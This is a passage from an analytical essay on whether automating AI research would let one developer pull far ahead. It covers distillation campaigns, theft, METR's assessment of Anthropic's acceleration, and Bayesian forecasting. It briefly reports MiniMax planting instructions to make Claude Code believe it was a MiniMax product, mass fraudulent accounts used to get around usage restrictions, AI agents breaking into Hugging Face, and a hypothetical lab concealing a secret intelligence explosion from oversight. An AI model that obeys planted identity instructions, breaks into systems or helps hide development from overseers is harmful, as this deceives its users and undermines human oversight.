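In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a more detailed model of the same kind to study agreements to pause AI. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. That makes c about 1.3. Gan fitted these figures to a scenario rather than measuring them. In the model, research with the best systems is ten times as fast as research with the weakest, given the same compute, but Gan assumes that the diffusion rate stays constant, so copying does not speed up.

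Kokotajlo also expected leaks and spying to stay at human speed. When a commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* raised this point, he agreed that it would matter but was unsure whether it would outweigh the shrinking of time leads. But some kinds of copying depend much less on people than spying does.

### Papers and people

American developers once published much of what they knew. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that OpenAI described the design, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed research on how to scale up models in 2022. Developers now disclose very little. Even so, Fist and colleagues think that most or all of the leading companies in the United States and China understand the general science of training. The remaining secrets are mostly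 about particular methods.

Developers' secrets may greatly reduce the compute they need. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period it covers, while technology specific to one developer changed the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of up to 61. The larger figure compares the extremes, not a leader and its closest rival, and the paper attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more compute. Still, a difference that large suggests that developers don't copy all of each other's methods within weeks.

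According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), developers with small budgets would catch up more slowly because of such secrets, but would still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stopped completely. The long run may be too late if research is moving ten times as fast and the leader needs only a few months to do something irreversible.

Automation makes published results more useful to rivals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, which gives an AI system the code and data behind a paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. A follower could use such a system to try out every promising paper soon after it appears. But a leader that knows this has more reason not to publish, and rivals wouldn't have the code or data for its private methods.

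People also carry knowledge between companies. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its new Superintelligence Labs, and by April 2026 its Muse Spark model was about two months behind the leading models. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Meta's recovery came from what the new staff already knew.

Automation will not make people change jobs any faster. If research runs at ten times the present pace and someone takes four weeks off between jobs, their knowledge will be as outdated when they start as nine-month-old knowledge is today. Fewer people may also have knowledge to pass on. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a hypothetical company in which a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. The company moves its junior researchers to other projects so that nobody notices a wave of departures,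 keeps its teams apart, and has AI systems monitor its computers for signs of whistleblowing.

However, each person who does leave might be more valuable to a rival. Today, a new employee who knows that a method works still has to help a team rebuild it, which can take months. A rival with good automated researchers might only need to hear which of a hundred possible methods the leader chose, because those systems could do the rebuilding.

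### Learning from a rival's outputs

The best evidence of fast copying concerns *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They can also distill a rival's model, though this usually violates the rival's terms of service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers asked Claude to write code, use software tools, explain its reasoning step by step and grade answers. A developer can use such grades to train its own model to give answers that score higher. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign,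 MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The volume has since grown. *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網, reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, to people linked to Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic's figure for Alibaba from May to July was more than 151 million, or about 1.6 million a day, with a peak of nearly three million.

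Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, go further than Anthropic. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies say that distillation significantly shortens development, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 37 days after Fable 5's public release, so if the agencies are right, it took Moonshot at most 37 days to collect the new model's outputs, train on them and announce the result.

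Kimi K3 did not catch up with Fable 5, though. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, puts Fable 5 at 163 on the ECI and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of about four months at the usual pace of progress. The report also cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts, and that benchmark scores cannot show how much Chinese developers gained from distillation and how much from their own engineering. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim that its rivals depend on it, and it uses the same evidence to argue for stricter chip export controls.

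A follower's AI systems could speed up most of this work by writing the questions, throwing out bad answers and starting training as soon as the data arrived. But the follower still needs enough chips to train its model, and the leader can also automate its defences. Anthropic has built tools that look for groups of accounts whose questions target the same narrow skill, and the three agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The distillers use resellers that replace each banned account with a new one, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

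So far the defences have slowed the copying but not stopped it. US rules already blocked direct access to Fable 5 from China, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, includes a case of illicit distillation from a Fable or Mythos-class model. No other kind of misuse in the collection involved models of that class.

No amount of distillation can reach a model that the leader does not let anyone else use.

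### Theft

A follower could steal a model that the leader has never released. With the model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets in training, it could run the leader's best automated researchers on its own chips. Theft would erase most of the gap at once, leaving the follower behind only by the progress the leader had made while the follower was moving and setting up the model. After that, a follower with equal compute could keep up, but one with fewer chips would fall behind again. The catch-up model describes gradual copying and does not cover theft.

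There is less evidence about theft than about distillation. Fist and colleagues want defence and intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility, which suggests that current protection is uneven. One person replying to Parker Whitfill's online post about fast followers thought a leader's weights were likely to be stolen.

AI can help both thieves and the developers they target. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so AI systems can already get into another AI company's computers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in its first weeks with partner organisations, and that fixing flaws has become harder than finding them. Delays in fixing them help attackers. But the leader can search its own systems with a better model than the thief has, and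 this advantage grows with the capability gap. Theft is therefore a bigger threat to a leader early in an explosion than later, if the leader uses its systems for defence and can install the fixes quickly.

Methods are easier to steal than weights. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up more than a terabyte, while a description of how to train it better might fit in an email. A follower with capable AI researchers could make good use of that description.

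### Suppliers and rediscovery

Rivals share many suppliers. A better Nvidia chip helps every developer that can buy it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* treats hardware progress as common to all developers, though it notes that a leading company might keep some of its own hardware improvements private. Automating AI research would change little about this at first, since the supply of new chips would still depend on how fast factories could make them.

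Companies that sell training data can learn what their customers are trying to teach their models. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which made training data for several leading developers, and OpenAI then began to end its work with the company. Automation could further limit what rivals learn through such companies, because if a developer's own AI writes its training exercises, no outside firm sees them. Distillers already use Claude to generate tens of thousands of such exercises.

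A follower can also find the same method independently, because developers are all looking in similar places. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that all the leading laboratories were focused on AI that improves itself. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a Beijing conference in March that developers could already see a practical path to self-improving models.

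Independent rediscovery should speed up about as much as discovery does, since it is the same activity. The catch-up model counts it as the follower's own research, so it keeps the advantage, a, small instead of making c larger. Rediscovery speeds up only if the follower has automated its research too. A follower whose people still do the research would rediscover things at the old speed while the leader moved ten times as fast.

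Once a leader releases a model with a new ability, its rivals also know that the ability is possible, which the leader did not know when it started. They often know roughly what the model costs to run, too. They can then drop approaches that could not have produced the ability. Today's AI systems may be especially good at the work that remains. Anthropic finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing goals.

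In one Anthropic project, AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the results of weak supervision and those of training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

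A follower trying to match a known result is in a similar position to those agents, because someone else has already chosen the goal. So while AI remains better at running experiments than at choosing them, automation could speed up copying more than discovery. This advantage would disappear once AI could choose goals as well as the best scientists. However, the project's result did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, and a method that a follower reconstructs in small experiments might fail in the same way.

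### Buying the leader's model

If AI systems do the research, a follower can buy research labour from the leader. Whitfill therefore questioned whether an intelligence explosion would secure anyone's lead, and asked whether anyone had shown that a leader could stop its rivals from buying this labour, by law or by technical means.

Rivals already buy such help. The three US agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write, analyse and improve its own software. MiniMax also planted instructions meant to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. Some purchases are legal. The Taiwanese article cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google sell advanced AI services to subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in Singapore, where American restrictions on sales to mainland China do not apply. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies'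 foreign subsidiaries.

Buying the leader's model would become much more valuable after automation. Today a coding assistant saves a follower's engineers some time, but a model that could do all of AI research would bring the follower's research staff up to the leader's standard. The leader's advantage would then come only from its better unreleased models, private methods and chips.

People who replied to Whitfill proposed ways for a leader to prevent this. It could use its best models internally and sell weaker ones, sell models that are very good at one narrow job, or sell finished products made by AI. It could also limit how much any outsider can use a model. Even a limit loose enough for ordinary customers might work well, because a company trying to automate its research would want to run millions of AI researchers, which is far more than most other customers need.

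### The wait before release

Rivals can't copy from a leader's outputs or buy its model until the leader releases something. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public got Fable 5, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 37 days after that, for a total of 142 days. If automated researchers had made Moonshot's part ten times as fast, it would have taken about four days instead of 37. The total would still have been 109 days, so copying would have been only 1.3 times as fast.

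If c rose by the same proportion in the catch-up model, from 2 to 2.6, a tenfold speed-up in research would produce a ratio of 4.6, much closer to the 7.4 if copying gets no faster than to the 1.22 if copying keeps pace with research. One case is not enough for an estimate, and Kimi K3 was still behind Fable 5 when K3 was released. But the case suggests that for followers who depend on released models, the leader's decision about when to release matters more than their copying speed.

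Some signs suggest that leaders will wait longer to release their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent acceleration is clear only when the data include the companies' stronger, unreleased models. When METR studied Anthropic's research, the company withheld most of the key evidence from publication, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic evidently believes that facts about its research process, and not only its models, could help its rivals.

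Developers also have financial reasons not to hold back their models. The table of arguments in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* includes the risk that a project that does not sell its innovations will lose to one that does. Kokotajlo's original argument relied on investors being willing to wait, but developers now have much larger computing bills and need customers to help pay them. Holding back a model would also become more expensive as research sped up. At ten times the present pace, a model held back for 105 days would go on sale after the equivalent of almost three years of progress at today's pace.

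Yet a company can earn money without selling its best model, because it only needs to offer something better than its rivals do. If two companies are nearly level, each has to release models close to its best, and followers can learn from both. But a company that is far ahead can sell a model slightly better than its rival's best and keep its stronger models for research. The models on sale would then stay close in ability while the internal ones moved apart, and public benchmarks would not show the widening gap.

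Automation may therefore affect some followers much more than others. Suppose one company gets only 10% of its growth from copying and another gets 80%, close to the figure in Gan's example. With c at 2 and growth of one log unit a year, the leader's system is 1.05 times as capable as the first company's and 1.5 times as capable as the second's. If research becomes ten times as fast for everyone and copying does not speed up, those ratios rise to 1.6 and 55. Companies that can automate their own research with similar amounts of compute could stay fairly close to one another, while those that mostly learn from released models could fall far behind.

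A strong developer could help the second group by releasing its weights, as Moonshot does. Rivals could then study the model and use it for research without limits or monitoring. But this would only help them reach the level of the best open developer, which may itself depend on a closed developer for much of its progress.

### Slowing down, sharing and restraint

The leader might also choose to let others catch up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Fist and colleagues, those who have suggested they would support managing the pace include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Hassabis.

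If the leader stopped completely, the follower would take somewhat longer to catch up than its lag suggests, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. In the illustration at the start, a follower 2.4 months behind would need about three months. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need 12. Faster copying would shorten these delays. If research and copying were both ten times as fast, the follower in the illustration would catch up with a stopped leader in about nine days.

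Gan shows that a leader can slow down and stay ahead only if it still moves faster than the follower could by its own research, or if it finishes first. In Gan's illustration, the follower's own research produces 0.6 log units of growth a year. If the leader slows from 1 log unit a year to 0.8, it stays ahead and its lead settles at a month and a half. If it slows to 0.5, the follower overtakes it in about ten months.

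This is why developers say they want to slow down together. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and argues that stopping alone would mainly change who leads. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a laboratory that slows its research may lose its commercial lead. The paper also considers a case in which all laboratories publish their findings immediately, so that they work from one shared frontier and differences in knowledge disappear. In practice, releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too.

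Governments can widen or narrow the gap. Fist and colleagues recommend tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and more help for companies in preventing distillation of their models. Both would make it harder for Chinese developers to stay close. They also suggest that, if automated research passed some danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move compute from that research to safety work, serving customers, or building applications. That would slow the leaders and could spread their capabilities more widely.

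Some restraints on a leader could unintentionally widen the gap. The US government has a programme of 30-day early access to new models, which lets defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers can use the same capabilities. At today's pace of progress, a 30-day delay sets rivals back little. At ten times that pace, they would wait through the equivalent of ten months of today's progress before they could learn from the model. If the developer could keep using the model for research during that time, the delay would also protect its lead.

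A pause that binds both sides would freeze the capability gap, but not the time a follower would need to close it. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing during such a pause, so a follower that secretly resumed research later would have more chips. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it resumed at the start of the pause, and less than six months if it resumed after two years. If the follower had as much compute as the leader from the beginning, it would need 4.4 months.

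## What partly automated research has shown so far

AI systems already do part of the research at the leading developers, which gives some evidence of how automation changes the pace of that research. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which let an outside organisation study its internal data in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no money for the work, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

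METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR considers it very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR varied its choices in the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

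METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other factors probably played a part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

Outsiders cannot check that split, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure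 how to combine it.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August, it said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, though not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). That version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

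The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it might reach the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

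### A jump or a faster trend

Claude Mythos Preview scored far above earlier Anthropic models, and a single large jump can make a trend look steeper. A jump puts Anthropic a fixed number of points further ahead of its rivals, whereas a faster trend widens the gap every month until the rivals speed up too.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with the same pace of progress before and after it. The internal models in METR's graph don't fit that pattern, and adding the newest ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But it is still possible that there was both a jump and an acceleration. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the data quite well.

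If Anthropic previously gained 15.5 points a year on its own index and a rival kept to that pace, a trend 1.9 times as steep would move Anthropic 14 points further ahead each year. A trend 1.63 times as steep would move it about ten points further ahead each year, in addition to any points it gained from the jump.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested another reason to expect the jump to be temporary. Mythos belongs to a new, larger tier of models, so Anthropic may have trained it with more compute than its usual trend predicts, and later models might fall back towards the old pace. METR's confidence that compute growth did not drive the acceleration counts against this, as do the internal models that came after Mythos.

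### The figure of 1.4

When METR included models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

If Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, part of the recent rise only corrects that error, and the true acceleration is nearer 1.4. If rivals' scores are inflated, the comparison with them is misleading, and an acceleration of 1.9 may be about right.

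In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist raises a third possibility, that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace of improvement once, about a year apart, rather than the industry's best score doubling its pace twice. On the public ECI, the best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Almost all of this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep.

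On this view, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. That would also help explain the 1.4, because the other developers' earlier record would already include their fast period. Nobody credited the 2024 speed-up to AI coding agents, which were too weak at the time. This account of how the acceleration began is consistent with METR's judgement that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's guess about why progress is still fast a year later, but the reasons for that guess are redacted.

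None of these figures can show that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. The 1.9 figure is relative to Anthropic's own past pace, and its rivals could have sped up just as much. If nostalgebraist is right, the company that METR studied was mostly catching up.

The episode suggests that two developers whose models are close may still adopt an important improvement at very different times. Suppose OpenAI's pace rose from 7 points a year to 14, while Anthropic's stayed at 7 for another year. OpenAI would have gained seven points on Anthropic, or one year of progress at the old pace. With a tenfold speed-up, the same delay would have put Anthropic a further nine years behind, also measured at the old pace. DeepSeek was quicker to adopt the improvement, and its R1 matched several of the early reasoning model's benchmark results within about four months.

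### From doubled progress to tenfold faster researchers

Cotra infers from the doubling that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. AI helps with only some of the things that drive progress, so it must speed those up by more than overall progress speeds up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra splits capability growth between training compute and better software. Compute growth did not speed up, so software must account for all of the extra growth. If software supplied a share s of the earlier growth, it must now improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for total growth to double. That is three times as fast if its share was a half, and 2.5 times if its share was two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

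Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that the speed of software progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

If compute growth does not speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which is a factor of 4 to 9. This result is sensitive to the assumption that labour and compute are equally important. The table shows the increase in labour needed under three weights, of which Cotra assumes one half.

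| Software speed-up | Labour weight 1/3 | Labour weight 1/2 | Labour weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 times | 27 | 9 | 5.2 |

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and growing compute used to make up for this, but at the new pace researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows only as fast as before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. She guesses that after several months of this, the speed-up must be around tenfold, though she considers much higher and much lower figures plausible.

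Cotra asks the reader to imagine researchers who live through ten days for every day outside, and who think, read, type and do everything else ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many researchers would speed up progress less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work. With Forethought's value of 0.6 for λ, which accounts for that loss, making software progress two to three times as fast would take 10 to 39 times as many researchers.

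Any error in the estimate of overall acceleration also grows at each step of this reasoning. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software progress needs to be 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which requires 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. METR's two main estimates of the acceleration, 1.9 and 1.4, therefore imply very different amounts of help from AI.

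More direct evidence is also mixed. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from the internal models, which is close to Cotra's answer. But in a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents estimated their work had become a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, even though they thought they worked three times as fast. On one version of the question, they put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to think that even these answers are too high.

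In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to the increase and calculated that, if each line of code was as good as before, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with him.

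Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely when Mythos came out. Its test is whether Anthropic would be equally happy keeping its AI or giving it up and having all its technical staff work four hours, without tiring, for every hour that passed. By that standard, a tenfold speed-up is a very large claim. If the earlier, lower estimates were right, it would also mean that AI's help had grown several times over in about half a year.

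Cotra expects the help to keep growing as the models improve. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

### Early automation and an explosion

Tom Davidson separates two conclusions that people have drawn from the METR assessment: that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and that progress will keep accelerating once it has. He changed his mind a great deal about the first and only moderately about the second.

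The case for early automation is that AI was already better at research than some observers had realised, and was improving faster. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Davidson assesses the chance of an intelligence explosion by examining a loop in which better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he did before, because a modest rise in ECI scores brought a large increase in labour. He became only somewhat more confident in the second link, since compute could still become scarce, and slightly more confident in the third. He thinks the whole loop still may or may not lead to an explosion. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects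 full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

Early automation and an explosion also affect the gap between developers differently. If research tripled in speed and then stayed at that pace, a three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at the old pace. If research kept accelerating, the same lead could equal years. The METR assessment is therefore stronger evidence about when the gap might start to widen than about how wide it could become.

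### What AI still does badly

METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could soon change. Anthropic's AI was therefore evidently not doing the whole job by the autumn. Progress can still double under those conditions, because AI that cannot invent a good training method can write the code and run the tests for someone who can.

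METR's tests of public models show a similar division. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems with checkable answers, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice.

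Until AI can make such choices, the quality of a company's senior researchers still limits how fast it can go.

### OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers

OpenAI has published more about its own research than Anthropic has. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it cautioned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much.

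A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measured how often the agents succeed at different kinds of tasks. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day.

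*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes OpenAI's data on the pretraining of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured each model's log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

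A sevenfold change in this measure can't be compared with Anthropic's 1.9, because nobody knows how many ECI points a given fall in log-perplexity corresponds to. Larger training runs or more code in the training data could also have caused some of the fall. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (自由時報, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the data with a warning that AI could greatly speed up the development of new models as early as 2027, and asked developers to agree on common limits.

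If AI's help did cause both changes, OpenAI sped up about four months after Anthropic. A company that doubles its pace four months late falls behind by four months of progress at the old pace, which takes two months to make up at the new one.

By contrast, Google's October safety report on its latest flagship model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some components are becoming automated, but people remain involved. If Google applied the same standard as METR, the leading developers would not be accelerating together, and Google would be falling behind the other two. But Google may have used a different standard. METR measured how fast benchmark scores rose, and a company's scores could easily rise faster with little change in how long a whole research project takes.

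On a more comparable measure, Google and OpenAI look similar. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses both companies' data to estimate the length of task their AI can complete 80% of the time in real work. His ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An extrapolation from benchmarks gives almost 27 hours, and he concludes that the popular forecasts are badly wrong.

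However, an 80% standard can exaggerate the shortfall. If more than a fifth of real tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information, no AI can reach 80% at any task length. Naam replies to this objection, and to the suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead of the others. He has little data on Anthropic, and criticises the company for keeping its data private.

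The main evidence about the Chinese developers is the models they release. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that Moonshot could still get near the leaders in October, but not whether it got there largely through its own AI's work or through copying.

### Have the gaps moved?

Public scores give little sign that the leading companies have separated. OpenAI's ECI score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra by mid-September 2026. That is 14 to 15 points a year, almost exactly the industry's usual pace since 2024. The change in OpenAI's pretraining either came too late to affect these scores or matters less for them than the sevenfold figure suggests.

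On the public index, Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart in February 2026 and two points apart in September, with OpenAI ahead. If Anthropic had sped up to 1.9 times its old pace while OpenAI kept to that old pace, Anthropic should have gained eight or nine points on OpenAI over those seven months, but it gained none. Anthropic may have held back its best models, or its internal tests may favour its own models. Two internal models in METR's graph share release dates with public ones, and dprkay calculates that each pair is only three weeks of progress apart. But the graph also includes a much stronger model, which dprkay takes to be an unreleased Mythos.

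The average lag of open-weight models showed no clear change in early 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell further behind the leaders in the autumn. This fits a widening gap better than the early 2026 data does, but followers usually fall further behind between releases anyway.

A separation would be slow to show up in lags measured in months, and its effect in points would so far be small. If one company doubled its pace four months before another, it would gain four to five points on the other, which is within the uncertainty of a single model's ECI score.

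## How much present closeness should change a forecast

The leading developers were close when people did all the research, and public scores suggest they are still close now that AI does part of it. Anyone who expected one of them to pull far ahead should take that into account, and how much weight to give it depends on when they expected that to happen.

### The likelihood ratio

A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by it:

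new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

If an observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the observation is.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that one developer will eventually be far more capable than the rest, and a 60% chance that gaps will stay small. The odds of a large gap are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Suppose also that if gaps are going to stay small, developers had a 90% chance of being as close as they are in 2026.

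The forecaster might expect an *early leap*, in which one project finds a crucial insight and jumps far ahead while people still do the research. A close race in 2026 is then surprising but possible, because the leap may not have happened yet. If closeness had a 20% chance under this theory, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. The odds drop to 0.15, a probability of about 13%.

The forecaster might instead expect a *late gap*, in which developers stay close until AI does the research and a short time lead then becomes a large capability gap. Such a forecaster more or less expected developers to be close before automation. If that closeness had an 80% chance on this theory, the ratio is 0.89, and the probability falls only to about 37%.

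The same fact should therefore reduce confidence in an early leap by two thirds, and confidence in a late gap by three percentage points.

Most people who expect a large gap probably give some weight to both theories. The table splits the 40% evenly between them.

| Theory | Before | Chance of closeness in 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early leap | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Late gap | 20% | 80% | 22% |
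| Gaps stay small | 60% | 90% | 73% |

The chance of a large gap falls from 40% to 27%, entirely because an early leap becomes less likely. A late gap becomes slightly more likely, because closeness was more probable under that theory (80%) than under this forecaster's views as a whole (74%).

All these percentages are invented, and no one could show that the 80% is accurate to within ten points. If it were 60%, a forecaster who believed only in the late gap would lower their estimate from 40% to 31%.

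The top place on the ECI had changed hands 17 times in about two years, but whatever kept the race close one month, such as a shared pool of researchers, probably kept it close the next month too. The 17 changes are therefore nearer to one piece of evidence than to 17. Applying the ratio again for each change would be a mistake, and would move the believer in a late gap from 40% down to 8%.

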